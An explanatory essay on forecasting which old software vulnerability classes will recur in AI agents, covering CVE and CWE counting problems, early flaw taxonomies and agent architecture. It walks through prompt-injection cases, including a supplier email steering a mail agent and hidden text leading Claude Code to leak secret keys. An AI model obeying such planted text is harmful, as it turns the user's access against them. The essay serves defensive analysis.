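# Forecasting which legacy vulnerability classes will reappear in AI agent systems

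## Vulnerability classes, AI agents and the question being asked

A vulnerability class is a family of software flaws that share one underlying mistake, such as running untrusted text as a command. The same classes have reappeared repeatedly as computing moved to new platforms. One of the newest platforms is the AI agent, a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a shell, files, a web browser or an email account. Security researchers use the history of older platforms to predict which flaws agents will have, but they disagree about how much of that history applies.

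### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and the public lists

Suppose a website lets guests download files from one public folder. The guest's browser sends a file name, and the site's code adds that name to the folder's address and returns whatever it finds there. File names can include a notation that means "one folder up". If the code doesn't check for it, a guest can download private files from outside the public folder, such as payroll records.

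The flaw in that version of the site's software is a vulnerability, which means a specific exploitable flaw in a specific product. The weakness is the kind of mistake behind it, in this case using a stranger's file name without checking where it leads. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances". The same code would expose nothing if the web server had no access to anything outside the public folder. A vulnerability class is the set of vulnerabilities that share both the weakness and the conditions that produce it. For the download page, the conditions are an outsider who supplies the name and a program that can open files both inside and outside the public folder.

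Three public lists record all this. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue of individual, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability has one record, which a partner organisation assigns and publishes, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. By its 25th year, the CVE Program had more than 400 partners in 40 countries.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of weakness. SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as part of a command, has a CWE number. A SQL injection flaw in one shop's checkout page would get a CVE number instead. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains this distinction. The download flaw belongs under CWE-22. CWE entries range from broad themes to mistakes specific to one programming language, which complicates counting.

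The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is much smaller. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy. A failed attack on a decoy machine counts as exploitation if the attacker meant it to succeed. Scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not count, so a demonstration against an agent will not by itself put a flaw in KEV. Since June 2026, a directive from CISA (2026) has made KEV status one of four factors that set how fast federal agencies must patch.

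### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a language model. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model on its own as a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and returns a probability for each possible next token. The model stores nothing between runs and cannot access files by itself. The context window is the text it takes as input. In a working agent, this includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned.

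Tools are the operations available to the model, such as reading a file or running a command. The model requests one by producing a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the operation and gives its details. Ordinary software known as the agent framework (some developers say harness) then carries out the operation. The framework also builds the model's input and enforces permissions. After each tool call, it adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the cycle in the company's coding agent as gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

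Other parts feed more text into the context window. Memory consists of notes that the framework saves in one session and loads in later ones. Add-on skills are packages of instructions, often from third parties. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the framework loads skills when a session starts and treats them as trusted instructions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a design in which a developer puts a data source behind an MCP server and AI applications connect to the server as clients. The server also supplies a written description of each tool, which enters the context window too. Li and colleagues warn that this description can carry instructions.

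Approval prompts and sandboxes limit what the agent can do. An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person agrees to an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts human operators as a weak link because a user may approve a request without understanding it. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent's tools can reach. OpenClaw can run tool calls inside a sandbox, but calls outside it run on the user's machine with full access to its files.

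### One request, followed through

Suppose a user types a request to answer a supplier's latest email with the delivery date from the order file.

| Step | What the framework does | Where untrusted text enters | Which authority it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Assembles standing instructions, memory, skills, tool descriptions and the request | Third-party skills and tool descriptions; notes drawn from outside material | None yet |
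| Read the email | Runs the model's call to the mail tool | The supplier's message | Access to the user's mailbox |
| Look up the file | Runs the model's call to the file tool | The file, if outsiders can write to it | The user's access to files |
| Send the reply | Runs the mail tool, perhaps after an approval prompt | No new text | The power to write in the user's name |

The supplier has no access to the user's files, but the agent does. Once the agent has read the supplier's email, everything the model produces depends partly on text the supplier wrote. If the email contains an instruction to attach another document, the model may produce a tool call that does so. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that the framework has no way to tell such a call from one the user intended.

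This is prompt injection. In any injection, an interpreter treats untrusted data as instructions, and here the interpreter is a language model. The same event is also a confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party tricks a program into misusing its own authority.

Removing unnecessary permissions would help only partly, because this task needs the mailbox, the file and the ability to send. The framework could restrict the agent to the orders folder, but a person or program would first have to work out from a one-sentence English request which folder the task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps, which generally serve a fixed purpose, so developers can list the required permissions in advance.

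### Two ways for an old flaw to return

OpenClaw also provides an example of conventional recurrence, in which an old weakness reappears in the ordinary code of an agent product and can be exploited whether or not a model is involved. Users reach OpenClaw through messaging platforms, and the software keeps a list of permitted senders for each platform. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the code repeatedly identified senders by details that could be changed on the platform, so anyone who could take on a permitted sender's details would pass the check. MITRE's term for this mistake, "modification of assumed-immutable data", dates from the early years of CWE.

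The other kind is model-mediated recurrence, in which an old flaw structure returns with the model itself as the interpreter, the checker or the deputy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiting system that sends a language model each applicant's CV with an instruction to score it. One applicant hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it. The attack could work even if every line of ordinary code in the system were correct.

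Real incidents can mix the two. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code in which text hidden in a code file led the model to read secret keys and pass them to a network command. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had not required it for this one. The attack was model-mediated in that the model followed the hidden text, but the gap in the approval list was an ordinary permissions mistake that an engineer could fix quickly.

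Forecasters have to specify which kind they mean, or nobody can score their forecasts properly. The forecast "Injection will be the most common class of agent flaw next year" could come true entirely because of careless code in MCP servers that passes text to a shell, with no language model involved. That result would seem to support a theory about models without having tested it.

The two kinds of forecast also rely on different evidence. For conventional recurrence, a forecaster can start from a base rate, meaning how often a class has appeared in comparable software, because web servers and developer tools have years of CVE records. A forecast of model-mediated recurrence relies much more on analogy, because no earlier generation of software had a language model as its interpreter.

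### Two questions and two opening positions

A forecast should cover both which vulnerability classes will appear in agents and how long defences will take, and it can be right about the first but wrong about the second. SQL injection is the usual cautionary example. According to David C, researchers first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it is now rare on websites. Someone who correctly predicted in 1999 that SQL injection would become a problem could still have been wrong by a decade about when it would decline.

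In Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security*, a March 2026 blog post, Hanel makes the case for relying on history, arguing that agents are repeating the history of computer security, but faster. The post was prompted by an OpenAI job advertisement for someone to forecast cyber threats 6 to 24 months ahead. Hanel mainly compares agents to Real Mode, the way early Intel PC processors ran. In Real Mode, a program's instructions, its data and the table of addresses the processor jumps to when interrupted all shared one memory with no privilege levels, so any program could overwrite anything. A language model likewise has no built-in separation between the developer's instructions and a stranger's text.

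Hanel also compares defences. Before processor designers fixed the architecture, defenders relied on pattern matching, rules of thumb and checksums. Hanel sees today's input filters and guardrails for models as similarly reactive, and so places agents in "DOS Mode", after the operating system of early PCs. Hanel expects the threats, including worms, and the mitigations that appeared from the 1960s and 1970s onward to recur. Hanel gives no counts to support the analogy and doesn't specify how compressed the timeline will be, so the forecast is hard to check against a date.

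Li and colleagues provide more support for the analogy. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in current agents. Only 11 were present in essentially the same form, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Another 26 existed without reliable enforcement. In their tests, for example, a file write that the file tool blocked could still go through the shell. Several attacks with new names were familiar ones. Memory poisoning, for example, is tampering with an unprotected data store.

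Most of these verdicts rest on the group's own analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms on three coding agents, and 16 results matched the analysis, 7 made it more precise and 2 overturned it. They also identified five problems that no operating-system defence transfers to directly, including an activity log that the agent can rewrite. Their findings support only half of Hanel's claim about timing. Agents acquired the functions of an operating system in about three years, but they still lack most of the protections that operating systems developed over five decades.

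David C takes the opposing position and starts from the model, which Li and colleagues deliberately left off their map. He argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because the remedy does not transfer. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can use parameterised queries, which fix the command first and guarantee that the engine never treats the visitor's input as part of it. A language model only predicts the next token, and training it to favour some text over other text adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk designers can reduce but perhaps never remove.

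In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) are less certain. They call prompt injection unsolvable at one point, then write that nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted inputs through the same channel can be made immune to it.

A further and perhaps more serious difficulty is that people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as those in the manual for a service it has to use, though nobody wants a web form to run its visitors' text as database commands. Perfectly separating instructions from data would prevent this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that browsers also load new code while running but can usually identify the address a script came from, whereas the source of an instruction in a context window is hard to establish. Yet the same paper traces all eleven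 attacks it studies to breaches of established security principles, and proposes enforcing those principles in software outside the model.

The two camps are therefore closer on the first question than on the second. David C himself warns that prompt injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, but he doubts that it will end the same way. Hanel's precedent includes an architectural fix, and in 2026 it was still an open research question whether anyone could practically build a model that provably keeps instructions and data apart. If the lasting defence has to be built into the framework, the time that operating systems and browsers took to confine untrusted programs would be a better guide to how long it will take than the history of parameterised queries.

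## Reading the CVE and CWE records

The simplest base rate is a class's share of the recorded vulnerabilities in comparable software. But organisations keep these records to track and fix flaws, not to sample the flaws that exist.

### From a discovery to a label

Suppose a researcher finds that a developer tool passes file names to the operating system's shell without checking them, so a crafted name can run a command, and reports this to the vendor. If the vendor is a CVE numbering authority, a partner of the CVE Program, it can assign the CVE number and publish the record itself. The record then goes into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NVD analysts have traditionally added a CWE label and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), although the numbering authority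 can also supply the label. In this example, the label should be CWE-78, OS command injection.

Some vulnerabilities enter the database late, and some vendors are listed under more than one name. Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020), in *Cleaning the NVD*, compared 107,200 entries with the web pages they link to and estimated that about 28% were added more than a week after the flaw became public. One WordPress flaw took five weeks. They also found BEA Systems under two names, with 171 vulnerabilities under one and 14 under the other. Counts by month or vendor can therefore be wrong even when the vulnerabilities are labelled correctly.

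MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) traces the CWE labels to PLOVER, a list that sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types. The first public draft of CWE appeared on 15 March 2006, and version 1.0 in September 2008. Because the catalogue started from flaws people had already reported, a new kind of flaw usually has to turn up several times before it gets an entry, so the earliest cases end up under an older or broader label.

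### Four levels of label

CWE entries come at four levels of detail. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the levels by how many of five aspects an entry specifies: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource.

| Level | Aspects specified | Example from memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Most abstract | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
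| Class | One or two | CWE-119, operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer |
| Base | Two or three | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write |
| Variant | At least three | CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow |

In this table, "class" is only CWE's name for one of its four levels of detail. A vulnerability class can be at any of those levels.

Suppose that of ten records describing memory flaws, one is labeled CWE-119, six CWE-787 and three CWE-122. A search for CWE-787 alone finds six. Including its variant, CWE-122, makes nine, and counting CWE-119 and everything under it makes ten. Each count is defensible, but if a forecaster counts one way for web servers and another for agents, the totals will differ even when the flaws are the same.

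This has happened in the Top 25, MITRE's annual ranking of weaknesses. In the *2020 CWE Top 25* (2020), CWE-119, a broad label for memory-buffer errors, ranked fifth, and CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, ranked seventh. A year later they ranked 17th and 20th. The *2021 CWE Top 25* (2021) describes the major difference between the two lists as a continued move from abstract labels to specific ones, so CWE-119's fall doesn't mean that programmers were making fewer memory errors.

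The choice of permitted labels matters too. Galhardo and colleagues found that the NVD's labels for 2019 used only 124 of CWE's 839 weaknesses. MITRE used to convert labels to a small subset before ranking them, but stopped for the 2025 list, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that six weaknesses were new to that list. Some of them were probably added because of the change in method.

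### Calculating a base rate

MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2007), by Steve Christey and Robert Martin, is a good study to practise on because it includes their full counts. It covers 18,809 vulnerabilities first reported between 2001 and 2006 and sorts most of them into 37 types.

In 2006, 944 of the 6,944 records (13.6%) were SQL injection. Another 780 were too vague to classify. Excluding them raises the share to 15.3%. The share could be as high as 24.8% if all 780 were SQL injection, but that is extremely unlikely.

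The choice of population makes a larger difference. Christey and Martin also separately counted the flaws in advisories from operating-system vendors, which cover the operating system and the main applications supplied with it. SQL injection made up 21 of those 1,295 records in 2006, or 1.6%. The base rate for software in general was about eight times as high. A forecaster studying an agent framework could reasonably use web applications, developer tools or a mixture of the two as the population, and should say which before looking at the results.

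A forecast needs to give a number or a share to be worth scoring. Predicting only that a class will appear tells us little, because 36 of the 37 types had at least one record in 2006. The exception, failure to release resources, may be an effect of labelling, because under the study's definitions, analysts had to use "memory leak" instead where it applied. The list left out rare types, so it exaggerates how reliably flaws recur.

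### When shares and counts disagree

The number of records for a vulnerability class can rise while its share of all records falls. The figures below come from Christey and Martin's count of vulnerabilities across all software.

| | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 1,432 | 6,944 |
| Buffer overflows | 279 (19.5%) | 541 (7.8%) |
| Directory traversal | 127 (8.9%) | 315 (4.5%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 31 (2.2%) | 1,282 (18.5%) |
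| SQL injection | 6 (0.4%) | 944 (13.6%) |
| PHP remote file inclusion | 1 (0.1%) | 913 (13.1%) |

Reports of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, nearly doubled in five years. But their share of all reports fell by more than half, because the total grew almost fivefold. Most of the growth came from flaws in web applications. These included cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, and PHP remote file inclusion, in which a website loads and runs code from an address the attacker supplies.

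Even Christey and Martin confuse count with share in their own study. They list directory traversal (the download-page flaw) among the types in noticeable decline, although its count had more than doubled. A forecaster needs the count to estimate how many fixes a team must write and the share to estimate which class will dominate.

The last three rows also show the risk of applying an old platform's base rates to a new one. Together those three types made up 2.7% of records in 2001 and 45% in 2006. A forecast that projected the 2001 shares forward would have underestimated their combined 2006 share by about 42 percentage points. The 2001 records already included all three types but gave almost no indication of how common they would become.

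### What the longer studies found

Later work, by contrast, appears to show that hardly anything changes. In *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape*, Gueye and Mell (2021) examined 118,173 vulnerabilities from 2005 to 2019 and called the landscape "almost static". This finding does not prove that the same classes keep coming back.

Gueye and Mell found that most published flaws continued to be easy to exploit over a network without a login. This doesn't prove that the same classes of flaw persisted, because their vulnerability "types" are combinations of CVSS ratings, which describe how an attacker reaches a flaw and how much damage follows. If SQL injection had replaced another remotely exploitable flaw with the same ratings, their charts would not have changed.

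*A Decade of Reoccurring Software Weaknesses* (Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the question because it ranks CWE weaknesses from 2011 to 2020. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (Garcia, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. At the detailed levels, only 19 of 88 possible weaknesses ever reached the top ten, and at the broad levels 17 of 39 did. Both figures would have been 10 if the ranking had never changed, so there was some turnover, but within a fairly small group. Injection and memory errors led, and SQL injection consistently ranked highest.

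Smartphones and cloud services spread during this decade, but the ranking of vulnerability classes changed far less than it did from 2001 to 2006. A new platform evidently doesn't always reorder the list. Agents could follow either precedent, and we can't tell which from records that predate them.

Rankings of this kind also depend on a formula. For each weakness, MITRE's official score in 2019 multiplied a frequency *F* by a severity *S*, and then by 100:

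*F* = (*N* − *N*min) / (*N*max − *N*min)

*S* = (mean CVSS score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

*N* is the number of CVE records with that label. Suppose one weakness has 2,000 records, the most of any, and an average severity of 6, while another has 100 records and an average severity of 9. If *N*min is 0 and severity runs from 0 to 10, they score 60 and 4.5. The rarer weakness scores much lower despite being more severe because counts vary far more than average severities. A few weaknesses have very many records, and most have very few. Galhardo and colleagues compared the official ranking with a ranking by frequency alone, using 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019. For lists of any length, the two rankings differed by at most three entries.

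To correct this, they took the logarithm of the count twice before scaling it, and made a small correction to the severity scale. In the example, the double logarithm alone changes the scores to 60 and about 68, which reverses the order. The official formula's bias toward frequency is harmless for a base rate, because the forecaster wants to know frequency. But it means that the "most dangerous" weaknesses in the title of the Top 25 are mostly the most reported ones.

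Changing the unit of counting can have just as large an effect. Garcia and colleagues scanned the published releases of Apache's Java libraries and found 1,285 distinct CVEs, or 528,090 instances when they counted each CVE once for every affected release. Deserialization of untrusted data, in which a program unsafely rebuilds objects from data it receives, accounted for more than 200,000 of those instances. The instance count is a reasonable measure of exposure, but it overstates how often programmers make the mistake because it counts the same mistake again every time a project ships a new version without fixing it.

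### Reported and exploited flaws

The top four weaknesses in the 2025 CWE Top 25, which CISA announced on 11 December 2025, were cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery and missing authorization. MITRE had not announced a 2026 list by late November 2026. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) applies the same scoring to 182 vulnerabilities from KEV and gets a considerably different order.

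| Weakness | Rank among exploited flaws | Rank in the Top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| OS command injection | 1 | 9 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 4 | 21 |
| Path traversal | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 | 1 |
| SQL injection | Outside the top ten | 2 |

MITRE suggests several reasons, including how easily scanning tools find a flaw, how useful it is to an attacker, and how easily defenders can detect its use. KEV can therefore also miss flaws whose exploitation is hard to detect. Forecasters should give different probabilities for a class being the most reported among agents and for it being the most exploited.

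The exploited ranking is also based on small numbers, and one of its top ten weaknesses has only seven mappings. CISA may add a flaw to KEV years after a programmer introduced it. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that 94 of the flaws added in 2025 had been public since 2024 or earlier, and one dated from 2007.

### "Stubborn" and "unforgivable" weaknesses

In August 2026, CISA published a review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of KEV entries map to "stubborn weaknesses", types that have been on the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019.

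The review separately discusses "unforgivable" vulnerabilities, a term from a 2007 MITRE report. These come from well-documented mistakes, have an obvious line of attack and are trivial to exploit. Help Net Security reports that three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met that test two decades ago. SecurityBrief applies the 41.5% figure to the unforgivable flaws, but Help Net Security applies it to the stubborn ones, as does the vendor Oligo Security in its own account of the review.

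A weakness is stubborn if it stays in the ranking year after year, and unforgivable if the mistake was easy to avoid. Weaknesses can persist because they are hard to eliminate, so a stubborn weakness is not necessarily unforgivable. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) described the 15 weaknesses that appeared on every list from 2019 to 2023 as the most challenging that exist.

The 41.5% is weaker evidence for forecasting than it looks. The Top 25 mostly measures frequency, so weaknesses that stay on it will fill a large part of almost any catalogue. Determining whether attackers favour these weaknesses also requires their share of all CVE records over the same period. If that share were also about 40%, they would be about as common among exploited flaws as among all recorded flaws. The figure does support a modest expectation that familiar weaknesses will keep producing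 exploited flaws, though well over half of KEV falls outside this group.

### What distorts the counts

**Researcher fashion** affects how many records a vulnerability class gets, and cross-site request forgery is the best example. In this attack, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as a change of password. Christey and Martin found five records of it in 2006, less than 0.1% of the total. But they warned that it was far more common, because consultants kept finding it in private work while other researchers weren't looking for it. They predicted a significant increase once researchers did. By 2025 it was third in the CWE Top 25. Christey and Martin got the forecast right by relying on what professional testers were finding, when the base rate alone would have led them to dismiss the class.

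A vulnerability class can also have an inflated CVE count because looking for it is fashionable. In Dark Reading's *Hot New OS Flaw*, Ptacek, of the security firm Matasano, objected to drawing conclusions about software security from CVE counts because people could test for some web flaws by typing into a browser's address bar.

CVE counts depend partly on who reports flaws and who assigns the numbers. In 2014, an organisation analysing phone apps announced more than 800 CVEs at once, which produced a visible bump in Gueye and Mell's charts. Vendors also differ in how much they disclose. In 2006, Christey and Martin could not classify 43% of the flaws in closed-source operating-system advisories, compared with 8% in open-source ones. At that time, CVE covered only software that vendors distributed and left out custom code running on a single website. If CVE similarly left out agents that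 run only on their vendor's servers, open-source agents would look worse by comparison.

CWE-20, improper input validation, is so broad that it could describe much of what goes wrong in software, including most injection. A record with this label gives a forecaster little help in deciding whether an agent passed bad text to a shell, a database or a file system. CWE-20 ranked third in the 2020 Top 25, and Oligo Security reports that CISA found it to be the most frequent weakness in both KEV and CVE, yet it is absent from MITRE's own KEV top ten. The CISA and MITRE rankings cover different periods and may treat broad labels differently.

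Some advisories contain too little detail for anyone to assign a CWE label. The problem may be growing because NIST no longer analyses every CVE, according to a post on home.social's *#cisa* feed, though one post is weak evidence for such an important change. If NIST prioritises certain products, the labelled records will over-represent them. A forecaster can check for this by comparing the proportion of unlabelled records in each group before comparing vulnerability classes.

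**AI-assisted discovery.** CISA's announcement, in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, presents the review as a baseline from before AI-assisted discovery becomes more widespread. A surge of new reports would raise the total, which the incident-response forum FIRST tries to forecast each year, and could also change the mix of flaws. Suppose a group of products contains equal numbers of path-traversal and authorization flaws, and an AI tool finds three-quarters of the path-traversal flaws but only one-quarter of the authorization flaws. The new records will show three times as many path-traversal flaws, even though the software hasn't changed. Comparing records from 2026 with earlier ones therefore requires some idea of which classes the tools find easily, and public figures on that are scarce.

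### The new labels for AI flaws

CWE only recently added entries for flaws involving language models. Version 4.15 added CWE-1426, for products that fail to validate the output of generative AI, and MITRE put an example of prompt injection under CWE-77, the existing entry for command injection. Version 4.16 then added CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for prompting a language model (MITRE, 2024). An analyst could plausibly have filed the same prompt-injection flaw under CWE-77 one year and CWE-1427 the next. A search for CWE-1427 alone will therefore show a rise from zero, partly because the label is new.

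In April 2026, CWE 4.20 grouped common AI-related weaknesses into a view, without adding any new ones. On 28 October 2026, MITRE released CWE 5.0, which contains 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. It renames "categories" as "groupings" because people kept confusing categories with classes. Entries can now include the phase of an AI system's development at which a weakness enters, and any other weaknesses that overlap with it. MITRE published version 4.21 on the same day for tools that still read the older format.

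These changes should make future labels more precise, but they don't affect the labels on old records. A forecast to be scored in 2027 should specify the CWE version it uses and list every label that counts towards the class.

Even a precise CWE label won't always distinguish conventional recurrence from model-mediated recurrence. Suppose an agent framework inserts text into a shell command without escaping it. CWE-78 applies whether an outsider sent that text directly to the framework or planted an instruction in a web page that led the model to produce it. A forecaster has to read the CVE description, and often the code, to find out where the text came from.

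## Defining a class by the conditions that produce it

Many vulnerability classes are named after the technology in which people first noticed them, which causes trouble for forecasters. If SQL injection is defined as a website passing a visitor's text to its database, a forecaster will rule it out for any agent that has no database, without examining the agent. If it is defined as an interpreter carrying out instructions that an untrusted person put in its input, it could appear in a shell, a spreadsheet or a language model, and the forecaster has to check each one.

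MITRE describes a similar problem from before CWE existed. Some descriptions of flaws focused on the attack or its consequences instead of the condition that allowed the attack, which made it harder to apply lessons from discovered flaws during development.

### The first attempts

Saltzer (1975) collected case studies of failed protection systems. People told him about many of the failures only after he promised the strictest confidence, but he found that many of these secrets duplicated failures already well known in other systems. He advised readers to ask whether each case was an example of a more general problem that probably affected the same system in other ways.

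The Research in Secured Operating Systems project (RISOS), at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, tried to identify the general problems. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) examines IBM's OS/MVT, UNIVAC's 1100 Series system and TENEX, a system for the PDP-10 computer. Its foreword expresses the hope that the work will reduce the tendency for "the same security flaw to reappear repeatedly in different systems".

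Abbott and colleagues open with the example of a program that asks to read from a tape or disk and then ends before the read has finished. The operating system clears away everything about the program except its entry in the memory map, which it keeps because of the unfinished read. When the read finishes, a different part of the system deletes the request but leaves the map entry, so the memory stays marked as occupied until someone restarts the machine. The same sequence worked on several operating systems running on different manufacturers' hardware, which led them to suggest that some errors were generic.

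They sorted operating-system flaws into seven categories: incomplete checks on parameters, inconsistent checks by different routines, private data left in shared memory, checks that go stale before use, weak identification or authorization, unenforced limits, and exploitable logic errors. Their examples include two classes that matter for agents. The first is a check-to-use race. A user asks the system to read data into a memory address, and the system checks the address and queues the request. While the request waits, the user changes the address to one inside the operating system, so the system overwrites its own instructions with the user's data. The second, which they call a "confused-deputy" routine, is a system service that checks a user's parameters properly when the user calls it directly, but not when another service passes them along.

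The Protection Analysis project, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, aimed to make the search for flaws as independent as possible of the skills and motivation of the people doing it (Bisbey and Hollingworth, *Protection Analysis*, 1978). *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, by Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek, describes the project's method. The method was to take errors already found in various systems, write a formal description of each type, and use these "patterns" to search other systems.

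*Protection Errors in Operating Systems* (Carlstedt, 1978) summarises one type of error as a variable whose value can change between two operations when the program assumes it stays constant. This summary doesn't mention disks, buffers or operating systems, so it would apply equally well to an agent that asks a user to approve a command and runs it a minute later.

*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) gives the best surviving account of how the project ended. The team recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems and sorted them into ten categories, which it later reorganised into four. The researchers thought their method worked very well for finding errors, but it was hard to automate, and attention moved to building systems without such errors. They never published the full database, and it no longer exists. RISOS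 also left out many details for fear of helping attackers. It is therefore hard to check how well either project's categories fitted the flaws they were based on.

The categories lasted longer. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* notes that more modern schemes generally contain them, and suggests that critics were perhaps unfair to call them ambiguous. Their ambiguity is still a problem for forecasting.

### One flaw, several classes

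Landwehr and colleagues collected 50 published flaws and classified each by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where it was. Of the 32 that people introduced by accident, 10 were validation errors and only 2 belonged to the group that includes check-to-use races. They warn repeatedly that the collection was not a representative sample, so the low count is no reason to expect few races in agents.

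They also observe that any taxonomy contains a theory of the things it sorts, so people should organise it around the questions they want to answer. Their own questions were about where designers and reviewers should spend their effort. A forecaster instead wants to know whether a flaw can occur somewhere new, and knowing that it entered during the design of a 1970s file system helps only a little.

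Bishop's *Vulnerabilities Analysis* shows how poorly the older categories can work, using a flaw made famous by the Internet worm of 1988. The program *fingerd* answers requests for information about a computer's users. It set aside 512 bytes for the name in each request and never checked the name's length. An attacker could send 536 bytes. The first 512 contained a small program, and the last 24 overwrote the stored address of the code *fingerd* was to run next, so that it ran the attacker's program instead.

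Bishop then tried to place this flaw in the RISOS scheme. It is an incomplete parameter check from the point of view of *fingerd*, an unenforced limit from that of the program sending the request, and an authorization failure from that of the operating system. At a more abstract level it becomes a stale check, because a stored address changed unexpectedly. The last reading seems a stretch for a simple overflow, but the other three are plausible. A forecast that authorization failures will be common in agents could therefore succeed or fail depending on which point of view the scorer adopts.

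The people building CVE had the same argument. In *Re: Level of Abstraction Issue* (1999), a message in the CVE board's archive, Pascal Meunier argues that nobody can decide whether two vulnerabilities are "the same" without first specifying a classification scheme and a level within it. He compares this to asking whether two animals belong to the same species, genus or family.

Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, had also taken biology as their model and wanted a unique place for every flaw. In *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, Bishop allows a flaw to belong to several classes and describes it by the set of conditions that must hold for it to exist. For the *fingerd* flaw there are four:

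- the program doesn't check the length of what it copies;
- nothing stops the user from altering the return address;
- the program doesn't check that the input looks like a user name or network address;
- the machine will execute data as if it were instructions.

Removing any one of these conditions stops this attack and may also stop others that depend on the same condition, including undiscovered ones. Some vendors only partly removed the fourth condition. They blocked the execution of data in the region of memory called the stack but still allowed it elsewhere, so their systems remained exposed.

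Bishop leaves open whether every vulnerability has a unique, minimal set of conditions. Forecasting doesn't depend on the answer, because it only requires conditions that are necessary for the class and that someone can check for in a new system.

### From an old flaw to an agent

Bishop's second example, a race in the UNIX terminal program *xterm*, can serve to show the steps.

1. **List the conditions.** *Xterm* ran with full administrator rights and could log a session to a file. It checked that the user had permission to write to the file, then opened the file by name. Between those two moments, an attacker could delete the file and attach its name to the system's password file. Bishop gives two conditions: a gap between checking a file by name and opening it by that name, and an attacker who can change which file the name refers to.
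2. **Strip out the platform detail.** Neither files nor names are essential. A program checks something and later acts in reliance on that check, and an untrusted party can change the thing in between.
3. **Ask whether each condition holds in an agent.** Suppose a user approves a command that runs a script in a shared project folder. The approval is the check and running the script is the use, so the first condition holds. The second holds only if someone untrusted can edit the script after the approval.
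4. **Note what would remove a condition.** The agent framework could record a fingerprint of the script when the user approves it, run a private copy, and refuse to continue if that copy doesn't match.

The table applies the same steps to three classes.

| Class | Condition | Does it hold in an agent? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | An untrusted party controls part of an interpreter's input | Yes, whenever the agent reads outside email, web pages or files | Reading only trusted sources, which rules out many useful tasks |
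| Injection | The interpreter can carry out that part as instructions | Yes for the model; for a shell or database, it depends on the framework's code | Fixing the command before adding the data; no proven equivalent for a model |
| Check-to-use race | A program checks something and acts later in reliance on the check | Often, as with approval prompts and checks on file paths | Checking and acting in one uninterruptible step |
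| Check-to-use race | An untrusted party can change the thing in between | Only if that party can reach it during the gap | Locking it, or using a private copy |
| Confused deputy | A program has authority that another party lacks | Usually, because the agent acts with the user's access | Granting no more access than the other party has |
| Confused deputy | That party can influence how the program uses the authority | Yes, if its text reaches the model | Keeping its text away from the model that chooses actions |
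| Confused deputy | The program doesn't check whether that party may cause this use | Often, because the source of an instruction is hard to establish | Tracking the source and checking it before each action |

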